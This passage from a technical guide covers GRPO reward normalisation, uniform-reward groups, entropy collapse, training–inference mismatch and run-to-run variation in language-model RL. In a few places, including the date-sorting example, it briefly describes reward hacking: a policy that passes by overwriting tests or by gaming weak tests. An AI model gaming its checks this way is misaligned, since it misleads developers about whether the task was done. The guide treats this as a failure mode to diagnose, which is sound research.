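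Whether this division helps depends on the grader. If the 0.001 reflects a real difference, such as a slightly faster program, the policy can learn from it with a full-sized update. If it comes from the judge's inconsistency, GRPO only magnifies noise, because dividing the rewards adds no information to them.

For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the division does to the update as a whole. Take the average direction of the passing rollouts and subtract the average direction of the failing ones. GRPO's update for the prompt is exactly this contrast multiplied by σ. Without the division, it is the contrast multiplied by σ². The identity holds for one group of any size at the first update after sampling, leaving aside the KL penalty and GRPO's limits on how far one update can move a probability. For a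 group of eight, the numbers are:

| Passes | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If the contrasts are equally large, a group with one pass moves the policy less than an evenly split group, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the table, the division raises the one-pass group's weight from 44% to 66% of the even group's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the common description that the division puts most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided. This is true of individual rollouts, since a lone pass gets a larger advantage than one of four passes, but not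 of whole groups with equally large contrasts.

### Groups in which every reward is the same

With pass/fail rewards, a group has no variance if all its rollouts pass or all of them fail. For a pass rate *p* and a group of *G* rollouts, the chance of this is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

With a pass rate of 5% and eight rollouts, the probability that all eight fail is 0.95^8, or about 0.66, and the probability that all eight pass is 0.05^8, which is negligible. So about two-thirds of the time, every rollout in the group gets the same reward and the group contributes no learning signal.

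| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of groups would be uniform, and with 64, 17% still would be. The model had solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them, and Bay and Yearick conclude that these 11.2% would give uniform groups at any group size. That share is probably too high, because some of the problems without a recorded success may be very hard rather than impossible. According to the table, a model with a true pass rate of 1% would fail all 64 attempts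 about half the time.

Researchers often call such cases *zero-variance prompts*. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) defines the term by the rewards in a single group. The name can mislead, because the same prompt may produce a group with mixed rewards the next time the software samples it.

AWS's rule of thumb for when to start reinforcement fine-tuning is that training may struggle if fewer than 5% of examples receive positive rewards. But the overall pass rate doesn't determine how many groups have differences in reward to learn from. Suppose 5% of all rollouts pass, and each prompt gets a group of eight rollouts. If every prompt has a 5% pass rate, about a third of the groups will contain both passes and failures. If the policy always passes 5% of the prompts and never passes the rest, no group will contain both.

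Groups whose responses all get the same reward can still affect the weights if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, so the penalty dominated the update, and training on these problems mainly kept the policy close to its starting point.

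### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced this as *dynamic sampling*. The paper argues that uniform groups shrink the effective batch, which makes the gradient estimate noisier, and that the problem grows as the policy comes to solve more prompts every time. The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 rollouts per prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Adding dynamic sampling raised average accuracy from 42% to 50%. Four other changes had already raised it from 30% to 42%, so the result doesn't show what dynamic sampling would do alone. Each step required more sampling, but the run needed fewer steps, and total training time hardly changed.

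Other researchers have found drawbacks to dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that after accuracy peaked around step 75, a run with dynamic sampling improved less than one without it and used considerably more computation. The paper attributes this to the removal of correct answers from within a group, but DAPO's published rule discards only whole groups, so the result may concern a different filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises an objection that does apply to DAPO's rule: with a fixed group size, very hard prompts are almost always discarded, so training concentrates on those of medium difficulty. It proposes varying the number of rollouts by prompt instead.

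Larger groups recover signal from hard prompts, but generating them takes more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 rollouts to achieve 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, while a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead describes a method that raises the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, for prompts whose rewards have stopped varying. The paper reports better average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

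A developer can also avoid many uniform groups by choosing prompts that the policy solves about half the time, as AWS's optional feature for Nova does. In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) store medium-difficulty prompts and reuse them with fresh rollouts, giving priority to those with pass rates near 50%. To reduce overfitting, they limit how soon and how often a prompt can be reused. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, the method reduced the number of zero-variance prompts and sped up early accuracy gains on six mathematics benchmarks, though they claim only this faster start. They also warn against relying on Qwen2.5-Math alone to compare methods, because it can respond to spurious rewards in ways that invalidate the comparison.

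*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by σ gives questions different weights according to their difficulty. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division and uses only the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. In a group with one pass in eight, the pass then has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. With scores of 0.800 and 0.801, the largest advantage falls to 0.000875, so such a small difference has little effect. The change doesn't help uniform groups, whose advantages are zero either way.

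Dropping the division slows learning on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, over 150 steps. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average pass rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Dynamic sampling was fastest but drew 3.5 times as many samples. In a real language model, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

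Some 2026 work gives rare successes more weight, the opposite of Dr. GRPO's approach. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that among groups with mixed results, GRPO tends to underestimate the advantage of a correct answer to a hard prompt, and that dividing by σ doesn't remove the bias. With a true pass rate of 5%, the advantage of a pass should be √(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 4.4, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies DAPO to give correct answers to hard prompts more weight. Whether a developer should give hard prompts more or less weight depends on the grader as well as the goal, because a grading error does the most damage when it produces the only success among many failures.

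None of these methods helps when the policy never succeeds. For that case, both AWS and Razin and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning first, so that the policy produces some good answers. In the 2023 experiments on NarrativeQA, reinforcement fine-tuning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates, higher temperatures and an entropy bonus did not improve it. With supervised training first, the reward reached 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps, still led to 96% of the reward reached after the full phase. Higher temperatures later worked in mathematics, which is consistent with this result because a model that ignores the task may give no good answers at any temperature.

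### Movement without a guarantee of direction

The argument so far holds even if the grader is inaccurate. Variance determines how fast a policy can move towards higher reward, but higher reward means better answers only if the grader is accurate. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, had high variance but disappointing true gains.

In the date-sorting example, suppose seven rollouts fail and the eighth passes only by overwriting the tests. The eighth rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had passed with a correct function. Dynamic sampling would keep the group because its rewards differ. If the policy later overwrote the tests in half its rollouts, a method that favours pass rates near 50% would select the prompt more often.

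## Stability: telling a failing run from a noisy one

A training run is *unstable* when the optimisation fails, meaning the updates stop raising the reward being optimised and the run does not recover on its own. The reward may collapse and stay low, the gradients may grow until the weights are useless, or the policy may swing between better and worse without settling.

Sampling noise can look like instability in the log, but it moves the mean reward without damaging the policy. One bad batch is therefore weak evidence of instability. The evidence is strong when the drop is much larger than the standard error, lasts for many steps and also appears on a fixed set of held-out prompts. In reward hacking, the optimisation works as designed on a flawed reward. *What Broke & Why* mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the updates were still raising the reward, whatever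 made accuracy fall.

### Reward variance in a failing run

In the second part of his guide, von Csefalvay reads high reward variance as a sign of unstable optimisation and suggests a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty. AWS gives a similar warning about rising variance. One way to test this interpretation is to check it against runs that are known to have failed.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in the software that generates the rollouts. Runs with vLLM, a widely used program, broke down. Runs with VeXact, a replacement that the researchers wrote for the purpose, stayed stable. The table gives their approximate mean training rewards, with the batch variance that follows if every reward is 0 or 1:

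| Model and software | Stage | Mean reward | Batch variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, vLLM | Before the decline | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, vLLM | Around step 650 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, vLLM | After step 1,665 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact | Stable | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, vLLM | Before the decline | 0.574 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, vLLM | After the decline | 0.255 | 0.19 |
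| Qwen3-30B-A3B, VeXact | Stable and improving | 0.753 | 0.19 |

In the smaller model, reward variance doubled as training failed, then fell to zero when the policy stopped succeeding at all. In the larger model, variance fell during the failure, and the failed run ended with the same variance as the healthy one.

Rising variance is therefore consistent with instability when a policy that usually succeeds begins to fail, but the falling mean shows this more directly. It can also indicate instability if "variance" means how much the mean moves between steps, and that movement is too large to be sampling noise. When a policy is learning a task it used to fail, treating rising variance as instability is misleading, because variance rises as the policy succeeds more often. Following von Csefalvay's advice in that case would slow down a healthy run.

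Low reward variance can also keep a collapsed policy from recovering. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its answers had grown to the token limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout failed, so in most updates the model had no reward differences to learn from.

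### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty about the next token. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has a probability of 99%. In *entropy collapse*, entropy falls to a very low level early in training, which can leave the policy stuck with a mediocre strategy.

Entropy can fall even when updates work as intended. Suppose a policy starts its answers to a prompt with one method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33. If the common method has a positive advantage and the update raises its probability to 92%, entropy falls to 0.28. If the rare method has the positive advantage instead and its probability rises to 12%, entropy increases to 0.37.

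*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change the update makes to its logit. The covariance was positive for most of training, so the updates mainly reinforced tokens that were already likely. As entropy falls, rollouts of the same prompt become more alike and more groups have uniform rewards.

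Cui and colleagues fitted this relation between entropy *H* and performance *R* on test problems:

*R* = −*a* × e^*H* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* come from the fit. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, performance is 0.24 at an entropy of 0.6, 0.38 at 0.1, and 0.40 at zero, which is the predicted ceiling, *b* − *a*. The model has therefore made most of its possible gain by the time entropy reaches 0.1. A blog summary of the same title (2025) reports that the experiments covered 11 models and three algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. So entropy normally falls in a run that is learning. The drawback in these runs was that reward plateaued early, not that it fell.

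To keep entropy up, the researchers restrained updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, using two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents their code for the verl training library, KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. *Recipe* reports improvements on all benchmarks, but in its own results Clip-Cov scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on AMC, a mathematics competition, at both model sizes.

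Later experiments weakened the idea that a policy must give up entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus, where entropy had collapsed. Across their runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Because the correlation varies so much between benchmarks, entropy is a poor basis for predicting performance.

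Near-zero entropy doesn't always mean that a run is failing. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter policy still solved 71% of MATH500. The run that collapsed to 0.2% in the same paper used Clip-Cov, a method meant to preserve entropy. Its failure doesn't show that Clip-Cov usually causes collapse, only that protecting entropy doesn't guarantee stability.

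Jin and colleagues also found that the limits on each update affect entropy. GRPO uses a *probability ratio*, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Once this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO usually stops pushing the token's probability further. The upper limit means that a token with a probability of 1% can be pushed only to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can be pushed to 96%. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further, and in these experiments it prevented entropy collapse. Less varied training data made the collapse worse, as did making more updates from each batch under the usual limits.

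*UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy more narrowly to repeated training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. Entropy rose in all three models tested when training excluded those tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

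For speed, most training systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this *training–inference mismatch*.

The difference matters because the update treats the rollouts as samples from the training program's policy. If they came from a slightly different policy, the average gradient points in a slightly wrong direction. The *mismatch ratio* for a token is the probability the training program gives it divided by the probability the sampling program gives it, using the same weights. This is separate from GRPO's usual probability ratio, which measures how far the policy has moved since sampling.

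*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a mismatch on one token can be enough to cause problems. In its training runs, the sampling program could give a token a probability above 0.4 when the training program gave it only 0.01, while typical differences in the same answer were around 0.001. Small differences can also accumulate. If the ratio between the two programs' probabilities were 1.001 for every token in an 8,000-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 3,000.

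In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the mismatch between training and inference to the number format. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, covers a wide range of values but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with 1.001 in the older FP16 format. To test the effect, the researchers selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve every problem on some attempts, a reliable training method should approach 100% accuracy on this set.

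With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the mismatch correction for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but the runs still collapsed. Discarding whole answers with large mismatch ratios kept training stable, but learning was slower and accuracy reached only 95%. With FP16, a basic policy-gradient method reached 99%.

Changing the number format affects more than the mismatch, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause. Another of their experiments helps establish it, because keeping BF16 for training but using more precise 32-bit numbers for sampling also prevented collapse, though sampling took nearly three times as long. The VeXact comparison provides the most direct evidence, because VeXact reproduces the training program's token probabilities exactly. In the larger model, held-out accuracy fell from 29.3%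 to 6.7% with vLLM and reached 53.4% with VeXact. The smaller model gave the same overall result with three random seeds. These experiments mainly used mathematics problems, so they don't establish how often mismatch causes failures on other tasks.

Developers can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by its mismatch ratio. This is *importance sampling*, a standard way to use samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. The correction removes the bias in the next-token probabilities, but a few very large ratios can make the gradient estimate extremely noisy.

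Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can make the two programs choose different subnetworks. Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction raised their upper limit on the gradient error to more than 20 times its uncorrected value.

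Capping the ratios reduces this noise but leaves some bias. Yu and colleagues argue that a single cap doesn't suit every token, because a numerical difference of a given size changes the ratio more when the model is less confident about the token. If the difference triples the odds against a token between the two calculations, the ratio is 2 for a token with a training probability of 50%, but only 1.02 for one at 99%. They therefore use a lower cap for tokens the model is more confident about. Of the corrections they compared on three mixture-of-experts models, theirs had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks.

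Other fixes reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes *routing replay*, in which the training program reuses the sampling program's choice of subnetworks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 by using 32-bit numbers in the final layer alone. In the VeXact experiments, putting a cap on individual tokens and rejecting badly mismatched answers together gave results close to those of exact matching. A developer without an exact reference would still have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

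### Extreme ratios after tool calls

Mean ratios can conceal instability that affects only part of a rollout. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports this in models that use tools. A search engine or program returns text that the model did not write, and this text can lead to situations that are unusual for the comparison policy (Microsoft's "reference policy"). That policy may then give the model's next tokens very low probabilities.

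A small absolute change in a token's probability produces a large ratio when the starting probability is low. A rise of one percentage point gives a ratio of 1.02 if the probability starts at 50%, but 11 if it starts at 0.1%. The variance of the gradient estimate grows with the average squared ratio, so a few such tokens can dominate it. As the model uses tools more often during training, more of its tokens start with a low probability.

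Microsoft tracked the *log-ratio*, the logarithm of the probability ratio, which is zero when the two probabilities match. For tokens before and after tool calls, Microsoft separately calculated the 95th percentile of the log-ratio's absolute value. Over training, this percentile rose steadily after tool calls and stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts. Mean reward, loss, entropy and overall KL divergence showed no matching change. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

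An example shows why the separate calculation matters. Suppose a training step has 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of which follow a tool call. Of those 1,000, 60 have an absolute log-ratio of 2, and all other tokens in the batch have 0.02. The mean over the whole batch is about 0.03 and the 95th percentile is 0.02, so neither looks unusual, but the 95th percentile among the tokens after tool calls is 2.

Microsoft also used *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the weighted ones. For weights *w*, it is

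(sum of *w*)² ÷ sum of *w*²

If 1,000 tokens all have a ratio of 1, the effective sample size is 1,000. If one of them has a ratio of 100 instead, the effective sample size falls to about 110. The average ratio is then 1.1, well inside the range from 0.5 to 2 that von Csefalvay treats as acceptable. The 95th percentile would not reveal the problem either, because 99.9% of the ratios are normal. To detect single-token failures like those in *LongCat-Next*, a developer also needs the maximum ratio or a count of extreme ratios.

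Microsoft describes its experiments as small, short and designed for diagnostic clarity instead of statistical power. It presents the effective sample size only as qualitative support, because the value depends on the time window and the structure of the batch. The published charts show the tail growing, but they don't show that this growth predicts a later collapse. Microsoft bases that claim on its experience with longer runs, for which it gives no data. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether the reference policy is the starting model or the policy that generated the rollouts. This matters because GRPO's update ratio uses the policy that generated the rollouts, so a large distance from the starting model would not by itself make the gradient noisy.

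### Variation between repeated runs

Two runs with identical settings can end differently if they use different *random seeds*. A seed is a number that determines the software's random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the tokens it samples. Variation between seeds makes it harder to tell whether a change in the settings improved stability or the new run was lucky.

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm on simulated robots with ten random seeds. They split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two learning curves were far enough apart to look like results from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting intervals that show the uncertainty from a small number of runs, instead of only an average.

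The problem remains in reinforcement learning outside language models. In *CRAX* (2026), which tests algorithms on simulated control tasks, the intervals with three seeds overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the methods was unclear. The average interval width for one summary measure fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

Many language-model studies use three seeds or only one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) and *Two is better than one* (2026) both say that repeating every configuration would have taken too much compute. The second paper instead tests its model every 20 steps, which tracks one run in detail but doesn't show how another would go. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), however, includes comparisons over 32 seeds. It treats each training run as one observation, because testing a model on 200 questions doesn't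 provide 200 independent training runs.

When researchers repeat successful runs, final accuracy often varies by about half a point to one point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of up to about 0.5 percentage points in a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 in a 7-billion-parameter model. In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs from the same starting model differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark.

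Variation of this size can hide a small improvement. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on AIME problems. The modified version's single-attempt accuracy was 0.1 points lower with the first seed, 1.0 higher with the second and 0.5 lower with the third. The main experiment used the second seed. The three pairs give a 95% interval for the average difference of about −1.8 to 2.1 points. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the modified version did better with every seed.

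*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a more consistent effect. Its method beat GRPO by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points in three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.9 points. Both intervals assume that differences between seeds are roughly normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check this.

Small differences in final accuracy are little help in estimating how often training collapses. If three runs all finish successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate three successes in a row would happen 5% of the time. With 32 successes and no failures, the upper limit is about 9%. Runs with different seeds can also begin hacking at different times, so their results may differ even if none is unstable.

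### Which log entries move first

The available experiments suggest different early signs for each failure:

| Failure | Early sign | Figures that may still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls quickly | Mean reward, which often keeps rising |
| Training–inference mismatch | The two programs' probabilities move apart | KL divergence and gradient size |
| Extreme ratios after tool calls | The 95th percentile of the log-ratio rises after tool calls | Mean reward, loss, entropy and KL divergence |

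When entropy collapse stalls a run, entropy clearly falls before performance plateaus, but this is of limited use as a warning because entropy also falls in runs that end well. A developer can check whether performance on held-out prompts has plateaued and whether a growing share of groups have uniform rewards. If both happen while many problems remain unsolved, low entropy is a plausible cause.

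The evidence for mismatch is stronger. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, every method that collapsed first showed a growing gap between the two programs' probabilities, while the gap stayed bounded in stable runs. They call the gap a potential early-warning signal but don't propose a threshold. To measure it, the developer has to save the sampling program's original probability for each token and compare it with the training program's.

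KL divergence and gradient size can react too late. In the smaller vLLM run, which recalculated the old policy's probabilities with the training program, KL estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward had already fallen from 0.87 to 0.40. The gradient spiked later. The KL estimates compared the current policy with the one from the start of the same update, so they didn't measure the distance from the original model. With the sampling program's recorded probabilities instead, KL did rise, but the reward fell without a comparable spike in the loss.

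The order also varies between failures of the same kind. In *LongCat-Next*, entropy and gradient size both surged at the same time as severe mismatches, and reward then fell. A monitor that flags only low entropy would have missed this. Answer length is another check. Khatri and colleagues found that runs typically became unstable when 10–15% of answers were cut off at the length limit. In the Clip-Cov failure, answers reached the limit at the same time as accuracy collapsed, so the published figures don't establish which came first.

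## Continued learning and distance from the starting model

*Continued learning* is improvement on the intended objective that carries over to prompts the policy has not trained on. Training reward alone doesn't show whether this is happening. It can rise because the policy has memorised its prompts or found a flaw in the grader, and it can look flat because the gains are too slow to see through the noise.

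### The path of variance during honest improvement

With pass/fail rewards, within-prompt variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so honest improvement makes it rise and then fall. Suppose a policy starts with a 5% pass rate on every prompt and improves evenly on all of them:

| Pass rate | Variance | Multiple of the starting variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 3.4 |
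| 50% | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 1.0 |

An alarm set at three times the starting variance, like rlwatch's warning, would fire when the pass rate rose to about 17% and stay active until it reached about 83%. In the toy policy with one adjustable number, the gradient equals the variance, so the alarm would be active while the policy was learning fastest.

Such an alarm can go off only from some starting pass rates. If the policy starts between about 9% and 91%, the variance can't triple, because it can't exceed 0.25, so the alarm wouldn't go off even if the policy began hacking. If the policy starts below about 4%, reaching 50% without hacking would also set off rlwatch's critical alert, which triggers at six times the baseline.

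Within-prompt variance behaves differently if the policy learns prompts one after another. Suppose each prompt jumps from a 5% pass rate to 95%, and half of them have done so. The mean reward is 0.5 and the batch variance is 0.25, as in the even case. But every prompt still has a variance of 0.0475, so the average within-prompt variance hasn't changed. A developer who plots only that average would miss that the policy has learned half the training set.

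Filtering prompts can also flatten the variance. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes sampling 128 rollouts per problem and training only on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%. Leaving aside the smaller reward terms for language and length, the variance of a pass/fail group that survives this filter lies between 0.09 and 0.25. The variance could stay in that range while the policy improves for thousands of steps.

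### Causes of a flat reward curve

AWS lists a plateau in the reward as a sign of poor learning, and the same guide gives a plateau as a reason to stop training. Either may be right, because a reward curve can go flat for several reasons:

| Cause | Pass rate per prompt | Held-out score | Check that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy has mastered the prompts | Near 100% on most prompts | High on prompts of similar difficulty | Fresh, harder prompts give mixed results |
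| The remaining prompts are too hard | Near 0% on the unsolved prompts | Flat, with the same kinds of prompt unsolved | Somewhat easier prompts give mixed results |
| The grader has a ceiling | Scores stop at the same level on many prompts | Stops at the same level | Answers of clearly different quality get the same score |
| Gains cancel losses | Rises on some prompts and falls on others | Flat overall, but moves within categories | The same prompts, tested at two checkpoints, move in opposite directions |

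A developer can remove prompts that the policy has mastered. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped each prompt once its pass rate reached 90%, reasoning that easy prompts usually stay easy. This raised the estimated ceiling on performance. However, if the policy later forgot how to solve a dropped prompt, the developer would notice only if a fixed test set included similar ones.

A prompt may look too hard because of bad luck or a wrong answer key. To find wrong answer keys, Microsoft AI looked at problems that its strongest solver rarely got right. A judge compared the solver's most common answer with the official one, in random order and without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the solver's answer, the team dropped the problem.

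A policy can earn the grader's maximum reward without mastering the task. Suppose a test suite contains three simple cases, and the policy learns to write code that passes them but fails on unusual dates. The mean reward reaches 1 and stays there. The policy would also score well on harder prompts with equally weak tests, so new prompts help only if they come with better tests. AWS advises checking the reward function against known good and bad examples, which would expose this problem if the bad examples include code that fails only on unusual dates.

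The mean reward can also stay the same while pass rates on individual prompts move far in opposite directions. Suppose a policy has a 50% pass rate on each of 40 prompts, and training raises it to 90% on half of them and lowers it to 10% on the rest. The mean reward is still 0.5 and the batch variance is still 0.25, but within-prompt variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09 and between-prompt variance has risen from 0 to 0.16. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a mechanism for such drops, which it calls *negative interference*. Because the policy trains on its own answers, the updates mostly reinforce answers to problems it already solves at the start, which can lower its success on others.

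### How long improvement lasts

Training can keep improving a model for thousands of steps. In ProRL, a 2025 project, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, according to Khatri and colleagues. The model made large gains, and the researchers reported that it used solution strategies the starting model lacked. They kept the run stable with a KL penalty, entropy controls and periodic resets of the policy.

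Khatri and colleagues went further, training an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted its pass rate on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* the ceiling, *C* the compute used so far, *C*mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* the steepness. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. Three runs of the same method gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

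On such a curve, a run can look finished while the model is still learning. With invented values of *R*₀ = 0.2, *A* = 0.6, *C*mid = 10,000 and *B* = 1, the pass rate is 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 50,000 and 0.56 after 100,000, so the second half of the run adds only 0.03.

That gain would be hard to see in the training reward. Khatri and colleagues' standard batch had 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If the prompts resembled the mixed pool described earlier, with pass rates of 80% and 20%, the standard error of one step's mean would be about 0.046. Their held-out test used the same 1,000 prompts every time, also with 16 rollouts each, so only rollout sampling adds noise, and the standard error would be about 0.003.

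Early progress predicted the final result poorly. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher performance ceiling. Smaller batches did better early in training but worse later. In some small-batch runs, scores on held-out prompts from the training collection kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. A rising held-out score may therefore not show continued learning if the held-out prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

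Companies report that larger models also keep improving. Microsoft AI describes *log-linear* gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount. The gain from step 1,000 to step 2,000 would then be about the same as the gain from step 4,000 to step 8,000, so progress would appear to level off on a chart with an ordinary time axis. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also describes log-linear growth on the training data, with accuracy rising on held-out tasks. The announcement is the company's own account, and its text gives no numbers for these trends.

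Microsoft AI's long period of improvement spanned more than one training run. When training collapsed, or when a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a base model on about a million reasoning traces from the earlier run and resumed reinforcement learning from there. The team often couldn't recover from a collapse by returning to an earlier checkpoint, because the instability was already in the weights many steps before performance dropped. The team also raised the limit on answer length in stages, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The result therefore shows how long a model can keep improving when a team repeatedly intervenes, which may be much longer than it would under a single fixed setup.

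### Gains that do not carry over

A model can improve at the subject it is trained on and get worse at others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse, even though they had the same training data. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every task.

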